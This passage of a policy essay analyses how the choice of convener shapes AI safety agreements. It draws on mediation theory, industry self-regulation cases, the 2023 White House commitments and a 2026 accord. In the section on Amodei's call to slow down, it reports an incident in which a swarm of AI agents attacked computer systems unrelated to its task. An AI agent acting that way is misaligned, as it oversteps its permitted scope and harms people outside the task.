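A convener who has tested the developers' models can tell them something they don't already know, but this helps only if they believe her. Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, argues that when a mediator has to warn one side that the other will fight unless it gets a concession, the warning is more credible from a mediator who favors the side that has to concede than from a neutral one. A mediator who only wants peace would give the warning even if it were false, while one who favors that side would give it only if it were true. This is an exception to the usual advice to choose somebody neutral because a person with nothing to gain has no reason to lie.

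Kydd compares two wartime warnings. In 1982, after Argentina seized the Falkland Islands, the US Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, sent an envoy to tell General Galtieri that Britain would fight. Galtieri did not believe it, and Argentina lost the war that followed. In June 1999, during NATO's bombing of Serbia, the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade. A Russian source later said that Moscow had told President Milosevic to take the threat of a ground attack seriously, and Milosevic accepted NATO's terms. Haig sympathised with Britain, so he had reason to send his warning even if he thought it false. Russia, by contrast, favoured Serbia and did not want it to concede more than it had to. Kydd notes that another scholar doubts both that Russia still sided with Milosevic and that the threat of invasion mattered.

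### Why a peacemaker's warning can be worthless

Kydd calls a mediator biased towards a party if she prefers the settlements that party prefers, and neutral if she wants the parties to settle but does not care on what terms. A mediator's warning is what economists call cheap talk, because she loses nothing by giving it and it affects the outcome only by changing what somebody believes.

Suppose developers A and B are negotiating over who bears the burden of a safety agreement, and will race each other to market if the talks fail. A doesn't know how much a race would hurt B. It asks for little if it thinks B is ready to race, and for more if it thinks B dreads a race. The more A asks for, the more likely B is to walk out. A mediator has some evidence about whether B dreads a race, and that evidence is right six times in ten.

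The table shows how often the talks fail if A believes the mediator. The figures come from the formulas and example values in Kydd (2002), the draft of *Which Side Are You On?*.

| What the mediator's evidence suggests | She says B is ready to race | She says B is reluctant |
|---|---|---|
| B is ready to race | 5% | 30% |
| B is reluctant | 3% | 20% |

The talks fail less often if the mediator says that B is ready to race, whatever her evidence suggests. A mediator who only wants an agreement would therefore always say so. A can work this out, so it ignores her even when she is telling the truth.

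Kydd then gives the mediator a stake in how well A does. If she minds a race as much as A does, she reports honestly when she values A's gains at between 78% and 138% of what they are worth to A. Below that range she still exaggerates the danger, and above it she plays the danger down because she wants A to demand more than A itself would choose. To be honest in this example, she has to be almost an ally of A, though a mediator who minds a race half as much needs only half the bias.

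An honest mediator doesn't always make talks less likely to fail. With these values, they fail 12.5% of the time with or without her, because A demands more after one report and less after the other, and the two effects cancel out. The mediator helps more when A would otherwise be overconfident. If B is reluctant five times in seven, her advice cuts the failure rate from about 29% to 21%. If A was already going to concede everything, her advice can make failure slightly more likely, since she will sometimes tell A to hold out.

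A party may accept a mediator who favours its opponent. According to Kydd, NATO wanted a mediator close to Serbia because nobody else could make NATO's threat believable there. A weak party has more reason to refuse, since the mediator might reveal its weakness, but refusing gains it nothing if others take refusal as a sign of weakness. The arrangement depends on others interpreting refusal this way, and it breaks down if they see refusal as strength.

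Kydd also doubts that a mediator can solve the problem as Hörner and colleagues propose, by promising to walk out of some talks between parties who both claim to be strong. When it is time to walk out, a mediator who wants peace would stay, because she already knows enough to prevent a conflict.

### Two meanings of "impartial"

Rauchhaus (2006), in *Asymmetric Information, Mediation, and Conflict Management*, concludes the opposite, that impartial mediators generally outperform biased ones. Part of the disagreement is over definitions. Kydd's neutral mediator doesn't care what the agreement says, whereas Rauchhaus's impartial mediator most prefers a settlement between the two that the parties are considering. Because she cares about the terms as well as about peace, she may be worse off if a false alarm frightens one side into conceding too much.

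Kydd himself moved partly in this direction. *When Can Mediators Build Trust?* (Kydd 2006) models parties who want to cooperate but are unsure whether they can trust each other. If they meet only once, they will believe a mediator only if she cares about the issue, wants a moderate outcome and does not stand to lose too much from conflict. A mediator who is biased towards one side or only wants cooperation fails to build trust. In both 2006 models, therefore, a mediator does best with moderate views of her own about the terms.

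A neutral mediator may also be believable because she wants to protect a reputation for honesty. In Kydd's later model, this motive can make up for a limited amount of bias or indifference. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues add in *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation* that mediators from democracies have more to lose from deception, because a free press is more likely to expose it. But Kydd identifies a weakness in relying on reputation in his 2002 draft. A false warning can go undetected, because if A heeds it and lowers its demand, nobody finds out whether B would have fought.

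The credibility problem may also disappear when neither party knows the facts. Kydd suggests in a draft that a neutral expert could tell both sides what an agreement is likely to do, since neither is hiding the answer. This matters for AI because developers are often unsure what a new model can do or whether a safeguard will work. A neutral body could judge well whether a test detects dangerous behaviour but still be a poor source on whether Google will leave the talks.

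### Evidence from wars and disputes

Rauchhaus tested his argument on SHERFACS, a dataset that divides each dispute into phases and ranks third parties on a five-point scale of bias. He followed the methods of an earlier study by William Dixon, which covered 640 disputes between states after 1945, as closely as he could. He found that impartial mediators did better than biased ones, and that mediation aimed at correcting the parties' beliefs did better than coercion.

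Research on civil wars suggests that a mediator need not be neutral to be effective. In *Research on Bias in Mediation*, Svensson (2013) reviews his own studies of these wars. Using data on internal conflicts from 1989 to 2003, he found that mediators biased towards the government were particularly effective at bringing about settlements. He argues that governments fear rebels will exploit the recognition and power a settlement gives them, and that rebels can ease this fear by accepting a mediator who is close to the government.

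Svensson's 2009 study compared the contents of peace agreements since 1989. Agreements reached with biased mediators were more likely to include power-sharing, the return of displaced civilians and security guarantees from outsiders. Mediators who favoured the rebels tended to produce political power-sharing and outside guarantees, while those who favoured the government tended to produce territorial power-sharing and amnesties for the government's side. The review gives the direction of these differences but not their size. If the pattern holds among companies, a convener's bias will affect what the agreement protects as well as whether anyone signs it.

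Mediators choose their conflicts, which complicates all these comparisons. Beber (2012), in *International Mediation, Selection Effects, and the Question of Bias*, argues that the third parties most likely to resolve a dispute are unlikely to step in. That would happen if outsiders with a stake in a war were both more eager to mediate it and worse at it. The conflicts with biased mediators would then differ from the others before mediation began.

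Differences in the cases mediators take can greatly distort comparisons of their success rates. Suppose easy conflicts settle 60% of the time and hard ones 20%, whoever mediates. If three-quarters of the conflicts that biased mediators take are easy, but only a quarter of those that neutral mediators take, the biased mediators will succeed 50% of the time and the neutral ones 30%, even though bias made no difference. If biased mediators instead took the harder conflicts, the same comparison would hide a real advantage of bias. Svensson found that mediators from inside the country at war tended to take the easiest cases.

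Beber's evidence that biased mediation works poorly is qualitative, so it doesn't give a corrected figure to compare with Svensson's. I put little weight on the claim that bias causes success, but biased mediators can succeed, since many have. The link between a mediator's sympathies and the terms of a settlement is also harder to explain by selection alone, although a state able to guarantee a peace may volunteer mainly where the parties want guarantees.

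Kydd's draft cites a test closer to his own argument, Christopher Gelpi's study of crises between 1918 and 1988, which found that challengers did worse when they were allied with the mediator. This fits the idea that a friendly mediator can persuade a party to concede. But an ally can also pressure a party by threatening to withdraw support, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

Neutrality may matter less if several biased mediators balance one another. In *Bias and balance in civil war mediation*, Menninga (2024) added up the biases of all the mediators in each conflict and found better prospects for peace where the government and the rebels each had a mediator who favored them. Svensson also thinks that coalitions of neutral and biased mediators can work well. For AI, this would mean pairing a convener that open-weight developers trust with one that closed laboratories trust,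 rather than looking for a single convener that nobody suspects of bias.

### What changes when the parties are companies

A company can leave a negotiation much more easily than a country can leave a war. Amazon stayed out of the White House accord and kept selling. Distrust of a convener should therefore affect which companies sign more than whether talks break down.

A summit host who wants a long list of signatories is much like Kydd's peacemaker. The host has a motive to tell each hesitant company that the others will walk out unless it gives way, so the company has reason to doubt the warning. It would be more likely to believe a convener who would prefer that the company not concede. For example, a developer that publishes its model weights would probably take advice to accept some limits more seriously from an open-source foundation than from a government that already wanted those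 limits.

Repeated dealings help neutral conveners. Frontier developers deal with the same few officials and organisations every year, and their staff move between companies, so a convener's lie is more likely to be discovered than a mediator's was between London and Buenos Aires. Svensson makes a similar point about insiders, who would have to go on living with the parties they misled. A standing body therefore has more reason to be honest than a country that hosts one summit.

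Kydd's model leaves out bias that comes from competing for customers, because his mediator is not one of the parties. A developer that convenes its rivals gains if they slow down more than it does, so its call for restraint is even less believable than Haig's warning, unless it also does something that would be foolish if the call were insincere. Kydd contrasts cheap talk with costly signals, such as mobilising an army. The equivalent for a developer is to accept a restriction before asking anyone else to.

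### A rival calls for a slower pace

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of the AI developer Anthropic argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up (Amodei, 2026). One reason he gave was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The other was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to its task.

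Amodei used a competitor's accident to argue for restraint, which could easily have looked like an attack. But he wrote that similar, less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic, and that every company should act as if the accident had been its own.

His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators continuing access to its work, much like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
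2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. This signaled its commitment at some risk, since it lets outsiders see the company's failures, but it did not by itself oblige Anthropic to slow down.

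*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of Dario Amodei's call to slow down. Sam Altman said that OpenAI would give evaluators the same kind of access, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), and his was the only reply with a promise that anyone could later check. Elon Musk replied "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the general direction.

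Amodei was also asking for something that already had support in the industry. In July, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, had asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI development. Anthropic had by then begun talks with OpenAI and Google about a standards body. The other chief executives may have been waiting for somebody to go first, so the speed of the replies is weak evidence that a rival makes a good convener.

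The government was less receptive. *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) recounts that Trump rejected the idea as a gift to China and, two days after the essay, called its premise a "sick conspiracy". But by the end of the month he had hosted the White House accord. Amodei later credited the accord with advocating steps similar to embedded evaluators.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. He also set out five elements for a law: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and control over the pace of the frontier as a whole. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes the speed limit as a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a new model to build the next one. Amodei also suggested that the government should be able to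 block training or releases. By then, Anthropic had delayed its next model's pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, by six weeks.

Leaders of other laboratories made statements within hours of his, but they did not adopt his text. Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI argued for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with each laboratory proving its safeguards before crossing the next threshold. Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said there was no way forward without regulation. After eleven weeks, VandeHei and Allen reported no new laws and no real enforcement.

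The developers readily agreed that they should slow down, but they did not agree on how. Amodei attributes his influence to a "race to the top", which doesn't require agreement. A company adopts a safety practice, recruits choose it for that reason, and its competitors copy the practice to avoid losing staff. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. This could explain why OpenAI matched the promise on evaluators, since a company can adopt that promise alone. It works less well for slowing down, because a company that waits while others do not may lose customers faster than it gains recruits. In the second essay, Amodei accepted that only a law could ensure that everyone complied.

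### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that an industry has bent to its own advantage. He argues that large laboratories can absorb fixed costs that small companies cannot. A $5 million audit would take 0.01% of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion a year, but half the revenue of one that earns $10 million. He added that such rules would not suit the many small custom models that businesses now use.

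VandeHei and Allen contrast this with safety advocates' longstanding point that small models can be dangerous too, especially if anyone can download and alter them. That is a reason to regulate small developers, but it doesn't reduce what the rules cost them. A better answer is to exempt companies whose models are far from the frontier. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, already directs its requirements for testing, risk reports and independent evaluation at frontier developers. The objection would then depend on where the law sets the threshold and who helps to set it.

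Another answer is that Anthropic is making a sacrifice itself. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports the delay, and six weeks is a long time in this industry. But a delay that Anthropic chooses for itself is different from one that everybody has to accept. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) objected in September that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company has less to fear from a rule that slows every company equally. Amodei made much the same point in favour of the plan in his first essay, writing that coordination would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

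Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, are similarly suspicious of the request for relief from competition law, which they call a ruse. They do not oppose safety talks, and they suggest how to structure them until the federal government takes the lead. They object to letting the largest companies set the conditions for their own meetings.

Some critics who don't sell AI models think Amodei asks for too little. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while the United States negotiates with China. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. Such criticism makes it harder to dismiss slowing down as merely a way to protect incumbents. But it doesn't show that Anthropic's version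 of the rules would be fair to smaller companies, because people can share Amodei's goal and still want someone else to write the rules.

The capture objection also grows stronger as the plan moves from a voluntary agreement to a law. A small developer that thinks a rival has drafted an agreement to suit itself can decline to sign. Once Congress adopts the same draft, the developer has to comply or stay below whatever threshold the draft sets.

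## What a convener can threaten or offer

A developer can refuse to sign a voluntary agreement it dislikes, but refusing is less attractive if it makes a stricter law more likely. Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, modeled this bargain between governments and polluting firms. In a simplified version of their model, a firm compares the cost of the agreement with the cost of the law multiplied by the chance that the law will pass. If a law would cost a developer 100 and has an even chance of passing, the developer will accept an agreement that costs up to 50, as long as signing removes the threat. If the chance is one in ten, the limit falls to 10.

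A threat of regulation may persuade companies to sign an agreement but not to comply with it. Suppose six developers have signed an agreement that costs each of them 20 to keep, and each developer that breaks it raises the chance of a law that would cost every developer 100 by eight percentage points. If all six break the agreement, each faces an expected cost of 48 from the law, so they would be better off if they all kept it. But a developer that breaks it alone saves 20 and adds only 8 to its own expected costs, because its rivals bear the rest of the expected cost. The threat therefore leaves the companies in a prisoner's dilemma unless something else penalizes a developer that cheats.

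Other kinds of pressure can fall on a single company, though each needs somebody willing to apply it.

| Source of pressure | Who has to act | Who bears the cost | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat of regulation | A legislature, or an agency with existing powers | Every firm, including those that complied | Firms do not expect a law |
| Purchasing power | Large customers, usually together | The seller that refuses | Customers split, or the seller has other markets |
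| Insurance | The insurer | The firm with the poor record | The firm can do without cover |
| Publicity | Anyone with evidence | The firm named | Outsiders cannot see what the firm does |
| Expulsion | The other members | The expelled firm | Membership is worth little |

### The 1995 DVD talks

In early 1995, two groups of companies were preparing discs that could hold a full-length film. Sony and Philips had the MultiMedia Compact Disc, while Toshiba, Time Warner, Matsushita and several others backed the Super Density disc. A player built for one would not play the other, and the companies remembered the expensive contest between the Betamax and VHS videotape formats. Both camps stood to gain from a single format, but each preferred its own, partly because the owners of the winning format's patents would earn royalties.

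The computer industry wanted to use the same disc for data. Alan Bell, a researcher at IBM, formed a technical working group of computer companies, which heard from both camps. In August 1995, Apple, Compaq, Hewlett-Packard, IBM and Microsoft announced that they would accept only one format, and the working group resolved to boycott both discs until the camps merged them. IBM's chief executive, Lou Gerstner, pressed the electronics executives directly. The camps agreed in principle about a month later and announced the combined DVD format in December. It kept the Super Density disc's physical structure and used Sony and Philips's method of encoding the signal, which reduced the disc's capacity from 5 to 4.7 gigabytes.

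The boycott threat was easy to believe because the computer companies were talking about their own purchases, whereas Kydd's peacemaker has to convince one side of what the other will do. The companies also had little to lose by waiting, since they could go on selling machines with CD-ROM drives. They cared little which camp's technology prevailed, so neither camp had reason to suspect that the demand for a merger was meant to help the other.

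The computer companies influenced only what they cared about. The patent owners later licensed their DVD patents through separate groups, so player makers had to deal with more than one. When the industry chose a successor to the DVD in the 2000s, the computer companies split. Microsoft and Intel supported HD DVD, while Apple and Dell supported Blu-ray, and the formats competed in shops until Toshiba abandoned HD DVD in 2008. Other things had changed too, including Sony's decision to put a Blu-ray drive in its PlayStation 3, but the second contest suggests that buyers can force a settlement only if they stay together.

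Banks, hospitals and governments that buy AI systems could similarly refuse to deal with any developer that had not passed an agreed audit. Their boycott would probably be harder to sustain than the computer makers', because having two disc formats hurt computer makers directly, while much of the harm from an unsafe model may fall on people who never bought it. Cheating would also be harder for customers to detect. A DVD that departed from the format would not play, but a model whose developer skimped on safety testing can work well for most customers.

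### Responsible Care without sanctions

In December 1984, a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked a toxic gas that killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, and the disaster damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Canadian producers responded with a program called Responsible Care, and the US trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted it in 1988. Members had to promise to follow its codes on matters such as preventing pollution, running plants safely and preparing for emergencies, and they reported on their own progress. In the program's early years, the association did not require outside inspections, publish each company's results or expel members for falling short.

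King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the promise changed what members released into the environment. They used data from 1987 to 1996 on some 3,600 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies. The data came from the Toxics Release Inventory, where US law requires plants to report their emissions of listed chemicals. They weighted the chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility's releases with those typical of its size and line of business. They could then test whether members improved faster than non-members after the program began.

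Members were improving more slowly than comparable companies. They had also started out dirtier, so the program may have attracted firms that were more interested in its good name than in changing. King and Lenox concluded that industry self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties. Their comparison could miss a benefit shared by all companies, such as non-members copying the members' methods, but it rules out the simplest claim for the program, that joining made a company clean up faster than its competitors.

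Two later studies by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger found mixed results. One, published in 2013, estimated that participants' plants emitted about 16% more toxicity-weighted pollution than similar plants outside the program. The other found that participation reduced accidents by about three a year for every hundred plants. One explanation is that an explosion damages the company's own plant and appears on the news, while steady emissions mostly harm other people and attract less attention. If so, a voluntary AI agreement might do more to prevent embarrassing incidents than to make companies pay for precautions that benefit others.

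In the 2000s the association, by then renamed the American Chemistry Council, filled some of the program's gaps by requiring members to have outside auditors certify their management systems.

### INPO and the regulator behind it

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 had a similar effect on the American nuclear industry. By the end of that year, the companies that ran nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The title of Joseph Rees's history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), refers to the executives' belief that another serious accident at any plant could close all of them. In the arithmetic above, this means each operator thought a single breach by a rival might impose the full loss on all of them.

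That belief gave operators a reason to watch one another, and INPO gave them a way to do it. About every two years, a team of INPO staff and engineers borrowed from other utilities inspects each plant and grades it from 1, the best, to 5. The reports are confidential, but INPO announces the grades at a private yearly meeting of the industry's chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant is in the room when his peers hear its grade.

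Embarrassment did not always work. INPO had criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, had not made the changes INPO wanted. In March 1987 the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, shut the plant after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its criticisms to the company's board, and the chief executive soon left. In Rees's account, INPO's authority depends heavily on the commission, which can fine an operator or close its plant when private criticism fails.

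The utilities' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, also requires its members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. The commission requires operators to insure against the cost of cleaning up after an accident. These requirements make expulsion from INPO a much more serious threat, because an expelled operator could lose its cover and, without a replacement, its permission to operate.

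Unplanned reactor shutdowns fell sharply over INPO's first decade. It is hard to establish how much of this decline INPO caused, because federal regulation tightened in the same years. Every American operator also belonged to INPO, so there were no non-members for the kind of comparison King and Lenox made. The case for INPO rests on Rees's detailed account of how it changed particular companies, in which INPO and the regulator worked together.

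AI developers may soon have a counterpart to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the US government may allow industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organization for safety and security standards. Copying INPO's inspections would be easier than copying the conditions that made them effective. When American utilities founded INPO, they mostly served separate territories, so lending an engineer to inspect another company's plant gave away few commercial secrets, whereas OpenAI and Google sell to the same customers. The national commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill noted this difference when it recommended a similar institute for offshore drilling, where companies also compete. It wanted the institute to be independent of the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's lobby, but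 the industry placed its new safety center there.

### How companies kept the 2023 commitments

When President Biden's administration announced the White House commitments in July 2023, it was also planning regulation. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* mentioned an executive order and the pursuit of bipartisan legislation alongside the companies' promises. The companies were to keep their promises until regulations covering the same subjects as the promises came into force. Biden issued the order in October 2023, but Congress passed no general law on AI safety.

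The companies made eight commitments:

1. Test models for dangers before release, using both their own staff and outsiders.
2. Share information about risks with other companies and governments.
3. Protect unreleased model weights from theft.
4. Encourage outsiders to find and report flaws, for example by paying rewards.
5. Develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and pictures.
6. Publish what their models can and cannot do, and the results of safety tests.
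7. Give priority to research on harms to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.
8. Build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

The July 2023 text applied only to models more powerful than any then released. A developer whose new models stayed behind that frontier could have signed without taking on any duty for them. That September, eight more companies signed a text that instead covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best. Apple joined in July 2024, bringing the total to 16.

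*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores each company on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the commitments. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about three-quarters of them and settled the rest with their colleagues. Most disagreements arose from vague commitments, such as the promise to advance privacy.

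| Companies that signed in | Number | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 7 | 69.0% |
| September 2023 | 8 | 44.6% |
| July 2024 (Apple) | 1 | 13.3% |
| All three rounds | 16 | 53.3% |

OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that the commitments better suited the first group's business practices. Scores also tracked membership of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body formed in July 2023. Its six members took the top six places and averaged 74.4%, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. All six members had signed in the first round. The seventh company in that round, Inflection, scored only 36.7%, below the September average, so signing early did not by itself go with a high score. But the Forum's members were also the largest developers of frontier models and had the most staff to document their practices, so the result doesn't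 show that the Forum improved their conduct.

Scores varied even more between subjects. Companies averaged 92.2% on marking AI-generated media, partly because those that made no audio or image models received the points automatically. They averaged 34.4% on rewarding outsiders for reporting flaws. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on securing model weights, and the average was 17%. (The paper's results section gives 22.9%, but only 17% fits the company scores it describes.) All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which they would probably have done anyway to attract customers. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

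These scores measure disclosure, and a company may have kept a promise without publishing proof. Secrecy about how a company protects its model weights may be sensible. A larger problem is that Wang and colleagues had no similar record for companies that did not sign, or for signatories before they signed, so we cannot tell from a score of 69% how much the commitments changed what companies did. King and Lenox could judge Responsible Care because the law required non-members to report their emissions too. The White House did not set up a way to monitor compliance, and Wang and colleagues recommend that future agreements require each company to publish a report on its actions, perhaps six months after signing.

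Trump revoked Biden's executive order after taking office in January 2025. No one formally withdrew the commitments, but the Biden administration, which had obtained them, was gone, and the Trump administration opposed the regulation Biden's had planned. In March, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, noticed that Anthropic had deleted the commitments from its website. People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) reports that Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, then said the company still intended to honor them. Publicity drew a quick reply because anyone could see the deletion, but outsiders could not check as easily whether a company had cut back its testing.

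The scoring period ended three weeks before the change of administration, so it can't show whether compliance fell once the threat of regulation receded. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, a 2026 paper, rates the design of frontier laboratories' voluntary commitments, including those of 2023, as failing on four of six dimensions of governance and strained on the other two. It rates the US Food and Drug Administration's rules for AI in medicine as strained on one dimension and no worse on any other. One of its objections to the voluntary commitments is that companies can revise them without anyone else's consent.

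Anthropic's safety documents show how a law can make part of a voluntary promise enforceable. According to Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments*, the company published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to meet the requirements of SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and other rules. It kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document and revised it in February 2026. Under SB 53, a large developer still writes much of its framework itself, but California can fine it for failing to follow what it has published.

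### The accord of September 2026

The White House accord of 29 September 2026, which grew out of Mark Zuckerberg's draft, bears the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". As webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out, each company is to put in place four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use. They are to cover cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and to stop models from hacking into other systems.
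2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator, which each company hires for itself, to assess the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors and sees that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. The text is more specific about organization than the 2023 commitments were. An outsider can more easily check whether a board committee exists than whether a company has advanced privacy. But the text does not define how much risk is too much, or what a company must do if an auditor finds a failed control that the company cannot fix. The findings go to the company's own board, and the company has no stated duty to publish them or show them to the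 government. By contrast, an INPO grade goes to the heads of rival companies and the insurer.

The accord had no penalties and no timetable. Mascellino notes that it created no new regulatory requirements, and Rugaber and colleagues report that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had previously promised to. A signatory could therefore have satisfied part of the accord without changing anything.

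After the signing, the government began to assign the later jobs of a convener. In early October, the president created a task force on AI (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. It held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter that gives it 120 days to decide how the government should handle advanced AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, are to lead a working group on the accord. Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary, is to build a system through which developers warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

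According to Stan, the task force's leaders warned the companies that they would not tolerate late reports, weak fixes or "a failure to take responsibility". They did not say what would happen to a company that fell short. At the same meeting, a report on AI risk was commissioned from the president's science advisers, but new laws or rules were not discussed.

On 3 December, the task force met the six signatories and agreed on dates. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies will also "aim to" have an independent board committee meet by 31 January to review compliance.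 The pledges remain voluntary, and Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

Dates make the accord easier to monitor. On 1 January, a journalist can ask Meta for the name of its auditor, and a refusal will be news. The 2023 commitments gave journalists no such date. But the new deadlines are mostly for setting things up, so a company can meet all of them by hiring an auditor who has yet to examine a model and adopting minimum standards it wrote itself.

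### A threat from a president who opposes legislation

On the day he signed the accord, Trump promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI and said the government would not support calls for guardrails. A developer that believed him would think a federal law very unlikely. If it estimated the chance at 5%, avoiding the law would justify accepting an agreement that cost at most 5% as much. The accord's terms fit this prediction, since several of its steps cost the signatories little.

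The 2023 commitments were also vague and carried no penalties, even though Biden wanted legislation. Two agreements with different companies and subjects are too few to show how much a president's attitude matters. At most, they suggest that a president's desire for a law is not enough to get strict terms.

A president who opposes legislation can threaten to stop opposing it. Congress needs a two-thirds majority in both houses to override a veto, so a president's change of mind can greatly increase a bill's chances. If a law has a 5% chance of passing while he opposes it and a 40% chance otherwise, dropping his opposition would raise developers' expected loss from the law eightfold. A president who already supported the law could not make the same threat, because developers would expect him to sign it whether or not they cooperated.

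The accord leaves room for such a threat. It says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, thinks this preserves the possibility of a tougher federal regime. For the threat to work, the companies must also believe Trump would carry it out. He might, if a breach embarrassed him more than a law would. He signed the accord himself and compared it to a constitution, so a conspicuous failure would reflect on him. The public might well support him. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken shortly before the signing, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

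The companies have reasons to doubt the threat. David Sacks, who advises the president on AI, treated the accord as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility, whereas Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it only a start. The Straits Times reports that some of the biggest individual gifts in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee that supports the president, came from people who run or invest in AI companies. Greg Brockman, who signed for OpenAI, and his wife gave the committee $25 million. A convener whose allies depend on the signatories' money has something to lose by penalizing them, though these gifts don't show that the donors bought a lenient text. The threat also affects companies differently. Anthropic has asked for a federal law, so it would fear only a badly drafted one.

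Congress does not add much pressure. Duball reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological change had made the House's earlier AI proposals obsolete and that consensus was "elusive". Courts may matter more. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face incident, and Anthropic has warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Such claims can give a developer a reason to maintain good controls whatever the president does. But the White House doesn't control these claims, so it cannot promise that a company that follows the accord won't be sued.

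The president has other options that don't require a new law. Federal agencies could buy AI systems only from developers that keep the accord. The Federal Trade Commission has long sued companies for breaking their published privacy policies, arguing that false promises deceive customers, and it could try the same argument with safety promises. When Trump listed the agencies that would deal with people who misuse AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the commission, as Duball noted.

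Trump can also offer rewards. Developers want data centers built faster, and many want a federal law that overrides the states' AI rules. On the day of the signing, he backed rapid data center expansion but did not publicly make his support conditional on the accord. A reward that companies expect to receive anyway gives them no reason to comply. If he withheld his support for overriding state rules until the auditors had reported, companies would have a stronger incentive than any he has used so far. This might also suit his opposition to regulation, because the companies would be earning relief from existing state rules.

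The task force has little time to judge compliance first, because its 120 days end around 12 February 2027, less than two weeks after the last deadline. By then it should know whether each company has an auditor and whether the board committees have met, but it may not have any completed audits.

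## How a choice of conveners changes the terms

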